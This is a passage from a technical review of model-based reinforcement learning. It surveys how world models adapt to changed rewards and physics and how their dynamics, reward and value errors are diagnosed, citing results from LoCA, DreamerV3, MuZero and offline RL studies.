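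With the LoFo buffer, a Dyna agent with neural networks came close to the best possible return in phase 2 of Mountain Car and a small grid world. No ordinary buffer of any size sustained this performance. In the grid world, the two largest ordinary buffers reached it briefly, while they held a workable mix of old and new data, but performance then fell. LoFo also needed far less memory, storing about 30,000 transitions in Mountain Car compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

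PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed the test on the robot arm, which needed about 25 actions to reach a target. At the end of phase 2, DreamerV2 with LoFo correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but had forgotten the reward at T2. These tests changed only rewards. If the dynamics changed, the distances between states could change too, and the agent would have to keep updating its measure of them.

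*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) appears to be the most recent LoCA study. Its agent divides the environment into regions by reward and, in its more economical version, gives each region its own reward head. After a change, it clears the old data for the affected region and retrains only that head. It adapted much faster than LoFo, although dividing states by reward suits a test with exactly two rewarding places. Alver and colleagues also tried a version of the test in which the zone around T1 becomes slippery in phase 2. The economical agent passed with the dynamics part of its model frozen, so it can't have learned about the slipping. The result therefore doesn't show that agents can adapt to a local change in dynamics.

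Alver and colleagues took their ordinary Dreamer and PlaNet baselines from the 2023 study. There seem to be no published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or recent joint-embedding planners, so it is unclear whether the failures reported from 2020 to 2023 persist in current agents.

The studies also lack an important baseline, a model-free agent with a replay buffer. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that passing the test is impossible without a world model, but the model-free agents tested were Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, both without a replay buffer. If a Q-learning agent kept its old transitions from outside the zone and replaced those from inside it, repeated updates on the stored transitions should spread the lower value of T1 through the whole environment, much as Dyna does. Alver and colleagues call a replay buffer a "non-parametric" model, and under that definition the claim still holds.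 But LoCA then tests whether an agent can reuse old experience selectively, which may not require learning to predict the next state.

### Stale data after a change in physics

In a related test, *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. One copy of the agent kept training on all its data. Another cut its buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000, and a third kept the data but restarted its dynamics model from scratch. The table gives average returns after the change.

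| Response | Doubled gravity, first 30,000 frames | Doubled gravity, next 60,000 | Weaker motors, first 30,000 frames | Weaker motors, next 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all data | 268 | 256 | 172 | 173 |
| Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 | 183 | 440 |
| Forget old data | 323 | 459 | 278 | 467 |

The agent that kept all its data did not recover. Emptying the buffer had failed in LoCA, but forgetting old data worked here because gravity and motor strength affect every state. Most of the old data was therefore wrong, and the robot kept collecting new data wherever it needed it. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept its data returned to about 900, its level before the change, while the one that forgot stalled at about 716. An agent therefore has to notice that something has changed and judge how much of its experience is still valid. Yang's agent can notice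 a change by monitoring its prediction error, which revealed the doubled gravity within 200 to 1,000 frames.

Yang tested one task, and all three runs per condition started from the same trained agent. The experiment included no model-free agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether having a model sped up recovery.

### World models that take the physics as an input

An agent could also prepare for such changes by training under many physical conditions. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, using DreamerV3 on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. They varied gravity in both tasks, pole length in the first and motor strength in the second, and compared four agents. The first trained only under the default conditions. The second trained under 100 sampled conditions but did not observe the context (the values of these parameters).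 The third received the context as part of each observation. The fourth, cRSSM, feeds the context directly into the dynamics predictor, decoder, reward head, actor and critic, so the latent state doesn't have to store it.

The scores below are zero-shot. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an agent trained for conditions like those in the test.

| Agent | Pole length, from images: inside the training range | Outside | Walker, gravity and motors, from state features: inside | Outside |
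|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default conditions only | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Varied, context hidden | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Varied, context in the observation | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Varied, cRSSM | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Training on varied contexts was enough for good performance within the training range, and the agent hardly needed to observe the context. Every agent performed worse outside that range. cRSSM did best with unfamiliar poles but scored only 0.37, and with the walker it did worse than the agent that never observed the context. Across all settings, cRSSM performed best on average.

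The models' reconstructed images suggest why cRSSM handled new poles better. Given a pole longer than any in training, cRSSM drew extra pixels on top of the longest training pole, while the model with the context in its observations drew only the longest training pole. However, a robot can't always measure its own context. Training under varied conditions is also a standard technique for model-free agents, and Prasanna and colleagues did not include a model-free agent trained under the same conditions, so the scores don't show how much the world model contributed.

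### Correcting a model with a little new data

If the change falls outside anything the agent prepared for, it needs some data from the new environment. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, pretrain a Dreamer-like model in simulation and freeze it. For each possible next latent code, the frozen model produces a vector of scores u. A small network then learns a correction e from the latent state and action, and the corrected prediction is

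P(next code) = softmax(u + e)

The policy trains in imagination under the corrected dynamics. The new data need no rewards, because the old reward head still applies. The method transferred a lane-following policy from simulation to a small wheeled robot using 10,000 real steps, or about 17 minutes of driving. It assumes that only the dynamics differ and that the encoder still works on real images. The researchers had to ensure separately that the encoder did.

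*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) used much less data. A robot arm planned with a pretrained world model to push a box to a marked position, and succeeded in 86.7% of trials. Before adaptation, a hidden weight that shifted the box's centre of mass reduced the success rate to 0%, and a cloth under half of the track reduced it to 3.3%. In simulation, Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations and has no world model, also fell from 96% to 0% when the centre of mass shifted.

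They then trained small corrections inside the frozen predictor and on its output, using three episodes with 24 camera frames in total. Success rose to 90% with the shifted weight and 100% with the cloth. Fine-tuning the whole predictor on the same data gave 20% and 100%. In simulation, the corrections raised success with the shifted weight only to 56.7%. Suliga and colleagues did not adapt Diffusion Policy, so the comparison doesn't show that a model makes adaptation easier. There is reason to expect it, though, because a model can learn from a failed push that would be a bad example to imitate.

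Lower prediction error did not guarantee better control. In simulation, corrections trained on the ordinary box removed almost as much of the error on the shifted box as corrections trained on the shifted box itself, but the robot succeeded in 6% of trials with the first set and 72% with the second. Perhaps most of the error was the same for every candidate action and so did not affect which one the robot chose. The corrections trained on the shifted box also lowered simulated success with the ordinary box to 54%, from 85.3% with the uncorrected model.

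### From a source task to a target task

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, use a world model to prepare training data for a later task. Their source and target tasks have the same dynamics but different rewards and starting states. In the source task, the agent trains an ensemble of models and plans with the penalized reward

r − λu

where u is the models' disagreement about the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty. Kim and Sreenath prove that the penalized return in the model never exceeds the true return, provided that u is at least as large as the model's real error and λ is large enough. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, so the first condition may fail in practice.

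WOMBET keeps trajectories with high return and low disagreement, relabels them with the target reward, and mixes them with new experience in the target task, where learning is model-free. In six simulated control environments, it matched or exceeded the final returns of SAC, PPO and TD3 with less than half as much interaction. Those three agents started from scratch, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of having earlier data. A model-free agent that relabelled its own replay buffer from the source task would have been a fairer baseline.

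Kim and Sreenath also gave WOMBET's generated data to other methods that pretrain on a fixed dataset and then continue learning, and WOMBET outperformed them. Because all the methods started with the same data, this result supports WOMBET's way of mixing old and new experience more than its use of a world model. Methods that trained only on the generated data did well when the source and target tasks were similar and worse when they differed moderately. The filter may contribute to this decline, because it selects trajectories that earned high returns in the source task, which may not include the behaviour that the target task rewards.

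## Diagnostic tests of what learned dynamics models get wrong

Training on data from only one successful kind of behaviour can cause errors in a world model as well as in a policy. A low score on a new task does not show that the world model is wrong, because the planner, the reward or the image encoder could equally be the cause. Researchers therefore also test trained world models directly, for example by giving them actions that the training policy would not have chosen.

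### Learning what usually happens next

The robot that only ever stepped right showed how a predictor can fit its data without using the action. Nam and colleagues give the general form of the problem. If a policy π collected the data, state s′ follows state s in that data with probability

P_π(s′|s) = Σ P(s′|s,a) π(a|s)

where P(s′|s,a) is the true dynamics and the sum runs over actions (for continuous actions it becomes an integral). A model can learn to return this average whatever action it receives. As Zhu points out, predictors without an action input average over the recorded behaviour by design.

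Suppose the robot steps right from cell 2 in 90% of the recorded cases and left in the other 10%. A model that ignores the action and learns only the average outcome gives cell 3 a probability of 90% even when a planner evaluates a left step. The recorded left steps increase this model's training error. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the training error can be zero. The model must still be wrong about some new combination of state and action, because it predicts the same outcome for two actions with different effects.

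Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model's predictions improve when it knows the action:

explained action information = error without the action − error with the action

To compute the error without the action, they average the model's predictions over the actions that the policy might take. They prove that the improvement from including the action can't exceed the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. In the corridor, where each move has only one possible outcome, this limit is the unpredictability of the action. In cell 2, it is 1 bit if the robot steps left and right equally often, 0.08 bits if it steps right 99% of the time, and 0 if it always steps right.

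Bateman and colleagues conclude that expert demonstrations severely limit how well any model trained on them can perform. Their theorem applies only to models tested on the same mix of states and actions as the demonstrations. It proves that a model gains little on expert data by using the action, but not that the model must be wrong about other actions. As they acknowledge, a model with a helpful built-in structure could still predict the effects of those actions correctly.

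Even a model that uses the action can learn the wrong effect. Suppose human operators open a gripper only when they can see that the cube is resting on the table, and the robot's camera doesn't show the table. The cube never falls after the gripper opens in the recordings, so a model may predict that opening the gripper is always safe. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes predicting what follows an action in the data from predicting what would follow if an agent chose that action. Using the first prediction as the second requires enough variety in the recorded actions and an argument that no hidden cause affects both action and outcome.

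### Familiar parts in new combinations

AnyGoal, a benchmark by Nam and colleagues, tests for this failure with eight variants of four standard tasks. The models train only on the original tasks. Statistical checks confirm that nearly all test values of each variable, such as the block's position or the action, lie within the training range and outside its sparsest regions. Another check measures how rare the combinations of all the variables are.

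Nam and colleagues tested five image-based models (LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, Sensorimotor World Model, and the generative models DriftWorld and IRASim). They also trained three predictors on the true state, such as the positions and angles of objects, so that vision errors couldn't affect the result. They used the same search procedure with every model to plan towards goals 25 steps away.

The table shows planning success for two of the image-based models and the range across the three true-state predictors. The last column gives the true-state predictors' error over five environment steps as a multiple of their error on the original task.

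| Task | Movement | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | True-state predictors | Their error, relative to original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (original) | Free | 89% | 100% | 99–100% | 1 |
| Follow a new route | Free | 81% | 100% | 100% | 0.01–1.03 |
| Push-T (original) | Contact | 85% | 85% | 89–93% | 1 |
| Avoid the block | Free | 27% | 85% | 99–100% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Stack the block crosswise on the target | Contact | 46% | 32% | 54–71% | 70–476 |
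| Push the block away from the target | Contact | 57% | 51% | 76–81% | 13–52 |
| Insert a peg (original) | Contact | 27% | 70% | 71–74% | 1 |
| Avoid the peg | Free | 28% | 74% | 81–92% | 0.08–1.5 |
| Extract the peg | Contact | 6% | 24% | 17–25% | 3.6–54 |
| Move a cube (original) | Contact | 31% | 73% | 21–30% | 1 |
| Move the arm without the cube | Free | 7% | 75% | 58–95% | 0.06–30 |
| Grip the cube diagonally | Contact | 27% | 52% | 11–19% | 0.6–1,026 |

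With the true state as input, planning success stayed the same or rose in all four free-movement variants, partly because the tasks are easier when the robot doesn't have to handle an object. In the contact variants, success fell and prediction error often grew by one to three orders of magnitude. Error also grew sharply in one free-movement variant, moving the arm without the cube, where two of the three predictors had errors 14 and 30 times as large as on the original task. Their plans still succeeded more often than on the original task. A planner has to find only one action sequence that works, and in free movement there are usually many.

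Some of the largest ratios of error on the variant to error on the original task reflect a very small original error. When the robot gripped the cube diagonally, the two predictors whose errors grew about a thousandfold had mean squared errors of roughly 0.05. The third predictor already had an error of 0.05 on the original task, and its error fell to 0.03 on the variant, so its ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean it learned the dynamics better.

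When models trained to push the block had to avoid it, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% to 27%, and DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%. But the true-state predictors, trained on the same pushing demonstrations, succeeded at least 99% of the time, so the demonstrations contained enough information about how the pusher moves. Sensorimotor World Model, which works from images, also kept its success rate of 85%. Expert behaviour alone therefore can't explain the failures. What an encoder learned from the training images may not carry over to images that combine familiar positions in unfamiliar ways.

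### Better predictions with worse plans

Unfamiliar images cannot explain failures in the TwoRoom variant. The agent is a dot, only its position varies, and the new triangular routes pass through positions that occur in the training data. Over 25 steps, all five image-based models predicted the new routes more accurately than the original ones. Yet planning success fell from 89% to 81% for LeWorldModel, from 90% to 73% for DriftWorld and from 76% to 62% for IRASim. The other two models stayed at 100%.

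Nam and colleagues suggest that a latent space can distort the differences that a planner needs. This fits the earlier finding that position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance that LeWorldModel's planner minimized in a similar task. The two generative models planned by comparing pixels, which may cause another problem. Once the small dots in two images no longer overlap, the pixel difference is about the same however far apart they are. In both cases, the planner could choose bad actions even if the model predicted the dynamics correctly.

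### Changing only the action

A more direct test holds the state fixed and changes the action. For each training state s with recorded action a, Nam and colleagues substituted each action a′ from a fixed set, usually of nine, and measured how far the representation φ inside LeWorldModel's predictor moved:

sensitivity(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′)‖

Sensitivity was lower in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behaviour. In the cube task, for example, experts mostly move vertically when the gripper is low.

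One would expect this pattern from a model that has partly learned the expert's habits. However, low sensitivity isn't always an error, since several actions have the same effect near a wall. A stronger test would compare the change in the prediction with the change in the environment for the same pair of actions.

### Warning signals

An agent can't run such tests while it acts, because it doesn't know the true outcome of an action it hasn't taken. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signals that need no labels or extra training. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with recorded actions and rewards. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4, a later member of the Dreamer family. They describe three types of failure and a signal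 to go with each:

- In perceptual failure, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction takes place. For example, an unseen maze may come back with the walls of a maze from the training data. The signal comes from decoding a predicted latent state into an image, encoding that image again and measuring how much the latent state has changed.
- In action-ignoring failure, the prediction looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the signal is how much its estimate still moves in the later steps.
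- In scene divergence, a rollout contains impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. The signal is the variation among predictions that start from different random noise.

Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. In about 9,000 held-out recorded sequences, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality. They also used AUROC to measure how well the signals identify failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, and chance is 0.5. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the one-step error by less than 10%, and a scene as divergent if the rollout was no better than repeating the last frame.

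| Signal | Ignored actions | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding and re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability during denoising | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Variation between random seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Motion alone predicts scene divergence as well as the signals do, so their high scores there are less impressive than they look. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so still scenes are more likely to count as failures. Dividing by motion also gives those scenes higher scores, which probably accounts for some of the signals' accuracy. Their advantage over motion is clearer for ignored actions. The AUROC figures compare whole tasks, so they don't measure how well an agent could predict when a rollout will fail.

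*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on real transitions. The network learns the direction and size of the correction that would make a predicted latent state a plausible successor to the current one. A large correction indicates an error, and the size of the correction at each image patch indicates where the error is. The method separated accurate from inaccurate DINO-WM predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in one navigation environment and 0.69 in another. It located errors more reliably in the second environment, where its average precision was 0.87, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

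The correction reduced prediction error by 6.4% and 3.0%. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the method can only move a prediction back towards reachable states, and much of the error is the difference between one reachable state and another. They did not test whether the correction helps a planner.

A detector that uses only the current and next states can't catch a key error in models that have learned behaviour in place of dynamics. If a planner inputs a left step and the model predicts the result of a right step, the predicted state is reachable, but not by the action given. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried inferring the action from the predicted transition and comparing it with the action given. This detector scored 0.49, no better than chance. They suggest that even the inaccurate predictions in their tests remained consistent with the action. Tests in their environments therefore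 provide little evidence of how well the detector would work on a model that ignores its actions.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, base their warning on the training data. For each alternative action b, they compute

certificate = predicted advantage over b − ε · ‖α_b − α_π‖

Here ε is the model's estimated error on held-out data. Each weight in α_π is the probability that the planner takes an action divided by that action's frequency in the training data, and α_b is the same ratio for always taking b. A rare action has a large weight, so the model must predict a bigger advantage before the comparison is reliable.

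In a simulated block-pushing task, 22% of decisions passed the certificate's check. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for decisions that failed, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The same share of decisions, chosen instead by the pixel accuracy of the predicted video, had an average regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest. The certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.67 across all decisions, which came from models trained on both good and poor data, but −0.40 among the decisions of a single model. The certificate is therefore better at identifying inadequate data than at ranking individual decisions.

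### Coverage or structure

Hansen and Wang conclude that these failures come mainly from poor coverage in the training data, and that researchers can fix them by changing the data. The original sampling favoured tasks with long episodes. In one experiment, they changed only the sampling, so that the model trained on every task equally often, and all their measures improved, including sensitivity to actions.

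They then adapted the model to the ten tasks it had never seen, using 50 new trajectories per task. To collect data without an expert, the agent planned trajectories on which the re-encoding signal was high, then carried them out.

| Data for adaptation | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No actions | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| High warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
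| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Acting at random without a model scored 0.118. By this measure, the data that the agent collected using the warning signal was therefore about 90% as useful as an expert's. All ten tasks are new environments, but they come from families that the model had trained on, and five come from the same family of small arcade games.

Adapting to random actions made planning worse than not adapting, although it greatly improved the predictions. One possible reason is that the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the data. If adaptation also retrained that policy, random data would have given the search a worse starting point and expert data a better one. Each score is also based on only three episodes per task.

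In other experiments too, the choice of data mattered more than the amount. Kim and colleagues found that when the data contained almost none of the actions a task required, reweighting the existing clips left regret at about 0.7. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut it to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for adding either more clips of the usual behaviour or clips chosen where the model was most uncertain. But when 5% of the clips departed from the usual action, the best form of reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.14. Choosing new data by the model's uncertainty worked less well here than in Hansen and Wang's experiment, perhaps because a model's uncertainty can be low even for actions that rarely appear in its data.

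Bateman and colleagues collected episodes in which the action had an identifiable effect on the outcome and the existing data gave little information about that effect. On Push-T, adding 500 such episodes to 3,000 expert demonstrations raised the model's accuracy in predicting the pusher's position under a weak policy from 0.27 to 0.49. A model trained on 300,000 expert demonstrations reached 0.28. The benefit was smaller for the block. When the policy pushed the block away from its target, the model trained on 300,000 demonstrations predicted the block's position more accurately than the model trained with the added episodes (0.28 against 0.20).

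Nam and colleagues accept that coverage matters but argue that covering every combination is neither realistic nor necessary. Suppose a state has ten variables with ten possible values each, which makes ten billion combinations. If the next value of each variable depends on only three inputs, there are 1,000 local combinations per variable, or 10,000 in all. A model that has learned these ten local rules can predict a state it has never encountered, provided that each rule receives inputs it has seen before. If rule k has an error of at most ε_k on such inputs, the total error is at most

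√( ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε₁₀² )

With an error of 0.01 per rule, that is about 0.03. This sparse structure also helped learned models in the factored environments of Young and colleagues.

The argument assumes that the model has learned the right inputs for each rule and when each set of rules applies, such as those for free movement or contact. Nam and colleagues don't prove that training on expert data achieves this, but their account fits the split in their results. In open space, the pusher's next position depends on little more than its current position and the action. How a block turns depends on its angle, the point of contact and the direction of the push, so the training data must cover many more local combinations. The diagonal grip also involves a kind of contact that is missing from the training data, so it tests more than the recombination of familiar parts.

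Hansen and Wang's evidence supports coverage as a cause, but it doesn't show that structure is unimportant, because they kept the same basic architecture throughout. The number of training frames was almost no help in predicting which tasks would fail, and distance from the training data predicted failure less well than the model's own signals. Both measures of coverage are crude, but these results leave room for other causes.

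LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model have nearly the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer the action from successive latent states. It succeeded in 85% of the trials that required avoiding a block, compared with 27% for LeWorldModel. The added objective may not account for the whole difference, because the models also differ in how they prevent representation collapse and in how many past frames they use. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) also made video models follow actions more closely by removing visual bias from their action representations.

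The results for contact were mixed. Sensorimotor World Model did better than LeWorldModel at extracting the peg and gripping the cube diagonally, but it had also done much better on the original peg and cube tasks. It did worse at stacking the block and pushing it away, although the two models had been equally good at the original Push-T task. In all four contact variants it succeeded much less often than on the original task, and even the predictors with the true state succeeded less often. Changing what the model learns to represent can apparently replace much of the missing data for free movement, but for contact, Nam and colleagues' own argument requires data on the relevant local interactions. None of these studies measured how much less of that data a model with a better structure would need.

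## Diagnostic tests that separate dynamics, reward and value

An agent with accurate dynamics can still plan badly, because it also has to judge the outcomes it predicts. Many planners score a sequence of H actions as

score = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴV̂(ẑ_H)

The dynamics model predicts the latent states ẑ, the reward head predicts the reward r̂ at each step, and the value function V̂ estimates the return after the last step. Any of the three can fail outside its training data while the others stay accurate.

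### One grid with three different faults

A robot moves through a grid with three rows and five columns. It starts in the bottom cell of the middle column, and walls on both sides of that column leave openings only in the top row. The charger was in the bottom right corner throughout training but is now in the bottom left corner. The shortest route to it is up twice, left twice and down twice. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

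Suppose the reward head correctly recognizes the charger, but the dynamics model was trained in grids without inner walls, so it predicts that the robot can walk through them. The plan "left, left" then has a predicted return of 0.9, compared with 0.59 for the real route. The robot pushes against the wall, replans and pushes again.

Now suppose the dynamics are correct, but the reward head predicts 1 for entering the bottom right corner, with or without a charger. This rule fits the training data as well as the correct one. When the charger is elsewhere, a robot that searches ten steps ahead still takes the shortest route around the wall to the empty corner. Accurate dynamics only make it more reliable at reaching the wrong place.

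Finally, suppose the dynamics and the reward head are both correct, but the robot searches only three steps ahead and uses the values it learned in training. No three-step plan reaches a corner, so the robot's choice depends on those values. It can reach the top of the second column or the top of the fourth. In training these cells were worth 0.66 and 0.81, so it goes right, although the true values are now reversed. It then stays beside the empty corner, where the old values are highest.

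| Faulty part | From the usual start | From the cell above the charger | From the usual start, with a deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Pushes against the wall | Reaches the charger | Pushes against the wall |
| Reward head | Walks to the empty corner | Walks to the empty corner | Walks to the empty corner |
| Value function | Walks towards the empty corner and stays near it | Reaches the charger | Reaches the charger |

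A wrong reward head and a wrong value function produce similar behaviour when the robot starts from its usual position. Moving it closer to the charger or letting it search deeper distinguishes the two errors.

Dynamics, reward and value are harder to separate in a trained agent. A reward head that is accurate on real states may fail on the distorted states that a rollout produces as it drifts. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the reward error by the reward head's own error plus a term for this drift. Over a whole plan, the reward head's own error grows linearly with the number of steps, while the error from drift can grow quadratically. To find the source of a failure, researchers therefore replace one part with its ground-truth version, or remove it, and see what changes.

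### MuZero's model and the policy that trained it

He et al. (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment gave. This comparison tests the dynamics and reward predictions together, without the value function.

For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps the model was unrolled for during training. He et al. then evaluated every possible eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every possible four-action sequence in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more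 deterministic.

No sensible agent would choose many of the unlikely sequences, so a more relevant test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the agent's later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where a five-step test may be too short to reveal it. These errors matter because search can't reliably find a better policy if the model's estimate of that policy's return is wrong.

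MuZero's search partly hides these errors because the policy prior steers it towards actions that are common in the data, where the model is accurate. He et al. exposed the errors by giving every action the same prior and replacing the value network with random rollouts in the model. Search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search in the true environment.

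Enough search improved on the policy prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander when the search used the prior again but still not the value network. The gains were much smaller than with the true dynamics, and search never beat the prior in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole confirmed that the prior led the search to trajectories with smaller prediction errors.

This test is harsher than MuZero's normal use. The complete agent, with its value network, performed substantially better when it planned than when it followed its prior. Extra training signals like those Anand and colleagues added might also produce a more general model. Still, a new task may require the actions that the prior makes unlikely and the model predicts worst.

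Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that other parts of an agent can also make up for poor dynamics. They rolled models forward along recorded random actions and compared the predicted latent states with encodings of the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. When they removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its dynamics alone, agents with accurate rollouts did as well as before, but image-based agents in Pendulum and Cart Pole, whose rollouts were very inaccurate, did much worse. As in MuZero, some of the measured inaccuracy may arise because random actions differ from those the agents usually take.

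### Failures with perfect dynamics

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the true dynamics to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Like MBPO, these agents train on short rollouts from recorded states. Most methods also subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. The table gives normalized scores for MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, and RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose, on the "medium" datasets of a standard benchmark.

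| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The short rollouts cause the collapse. Suppose the recorded data contain only cell 1 of a corridor, and rollouts last two steps. The robot can reach cell 3 only on the last step, so no rollout continues from there and training never corrects that cell's value. The value of stepping right from cell 2 depends on the value of cell 3. If cell 3's value starts too high, the policy learns to head there and the error spreads to other cells. Sims and colleagues call states like cell 3 edge-of-reach.

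On the walker, the agents' value estimates grew exponentially. False rewards in the model would have had to be around 100 million to explain this growth, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional environment, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states solved the problem, although these made up just 0.4% of the states in training.

Switching to the true dynamics also removed the penalty, since a perfect model has no uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself is harmful. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalty had accidentally hidden the value problem, because models tend to be most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. RAVL instead trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which works with or without model errors. The problem also arises only when the set of starting states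 is limited. An agent that keeps collecting data can visit the neglected states and correct their values.

Perfect dynamics also made little difference in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), which used short rollouts to improve critic or actor training. On average, critic training did slightly better with the true simulator, and actor training did slightly better with the learned model.

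More recent work has found value errors in TD-MPC2, which adds a value estimate at the end of each plan. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports persistent overestimation, which worsens in complex humanoid tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found underestimation in a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning. When this version evaluated a much stronger policy on a task with a simulated running dog, it gave every episode nearly the same value, which was far too low. Training with planning made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner tried more varied actions. Varied data may not always be enough, because *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that MuZero's loss for learning values can favour wrong values even if the model's dynamics are exactly right.

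### Values learned from imagined states

Unlike the true dynamics, a flawed model can predict states that the agent can never reach. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, using Borderworld, a 42×42 grid with a border that the agent can't enter. They gave Dyna agents a model that was perfect except that it allowed steps into and within the border, and set all initial values to 1.

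Real experience corrects the values of the cells that the agent visits, but the agent can't visit the border, so the border's wrong value is never corrected. Each imagined step into the border therefore raises the value of the real cell next to it. The agent keeps walking against the border instead of going to the goal, so a model error of a single cell can ruin its behaviour.

Aminmansour and colleagues propose using a predecessor model, which predicts what state might have come before a real one. The agent updates the value of the imagined earlier state towards the value of the real later state, so wrong values of imagined states no longer serve as targets for real ones. In Borderworld, the two methods that updated only towards real states did well, while the three that also updated towards imagined states soon stopped improving.

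A second comparison of the same methods used models learned from data on three standard tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, all three methods that updated towards the values of imagined states did worse than Q-learning without a model. In Cart Pole, two of them did better than Q-learning. The method that ran the model backwards for several steps did best overall. A version that went back only one step also avoided updating towards imagined states, but it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread rewards too slowly. Inaccurate values for imagined states therefore explain only part of the differences between methods.

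### Better predictions, worse control

Researchers usually train a dynamics model to give recorded transitions a high likelihood, then use it to maximize reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a higher likelihood does not always lead to more reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart and pole and 2,400 of a half-cheetah robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward that a planner earned using it. Likelihood and reward tended to rise together when likelihood was measured on expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the whole state space. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives correlations as low as 0.07 for the half-cheetah.

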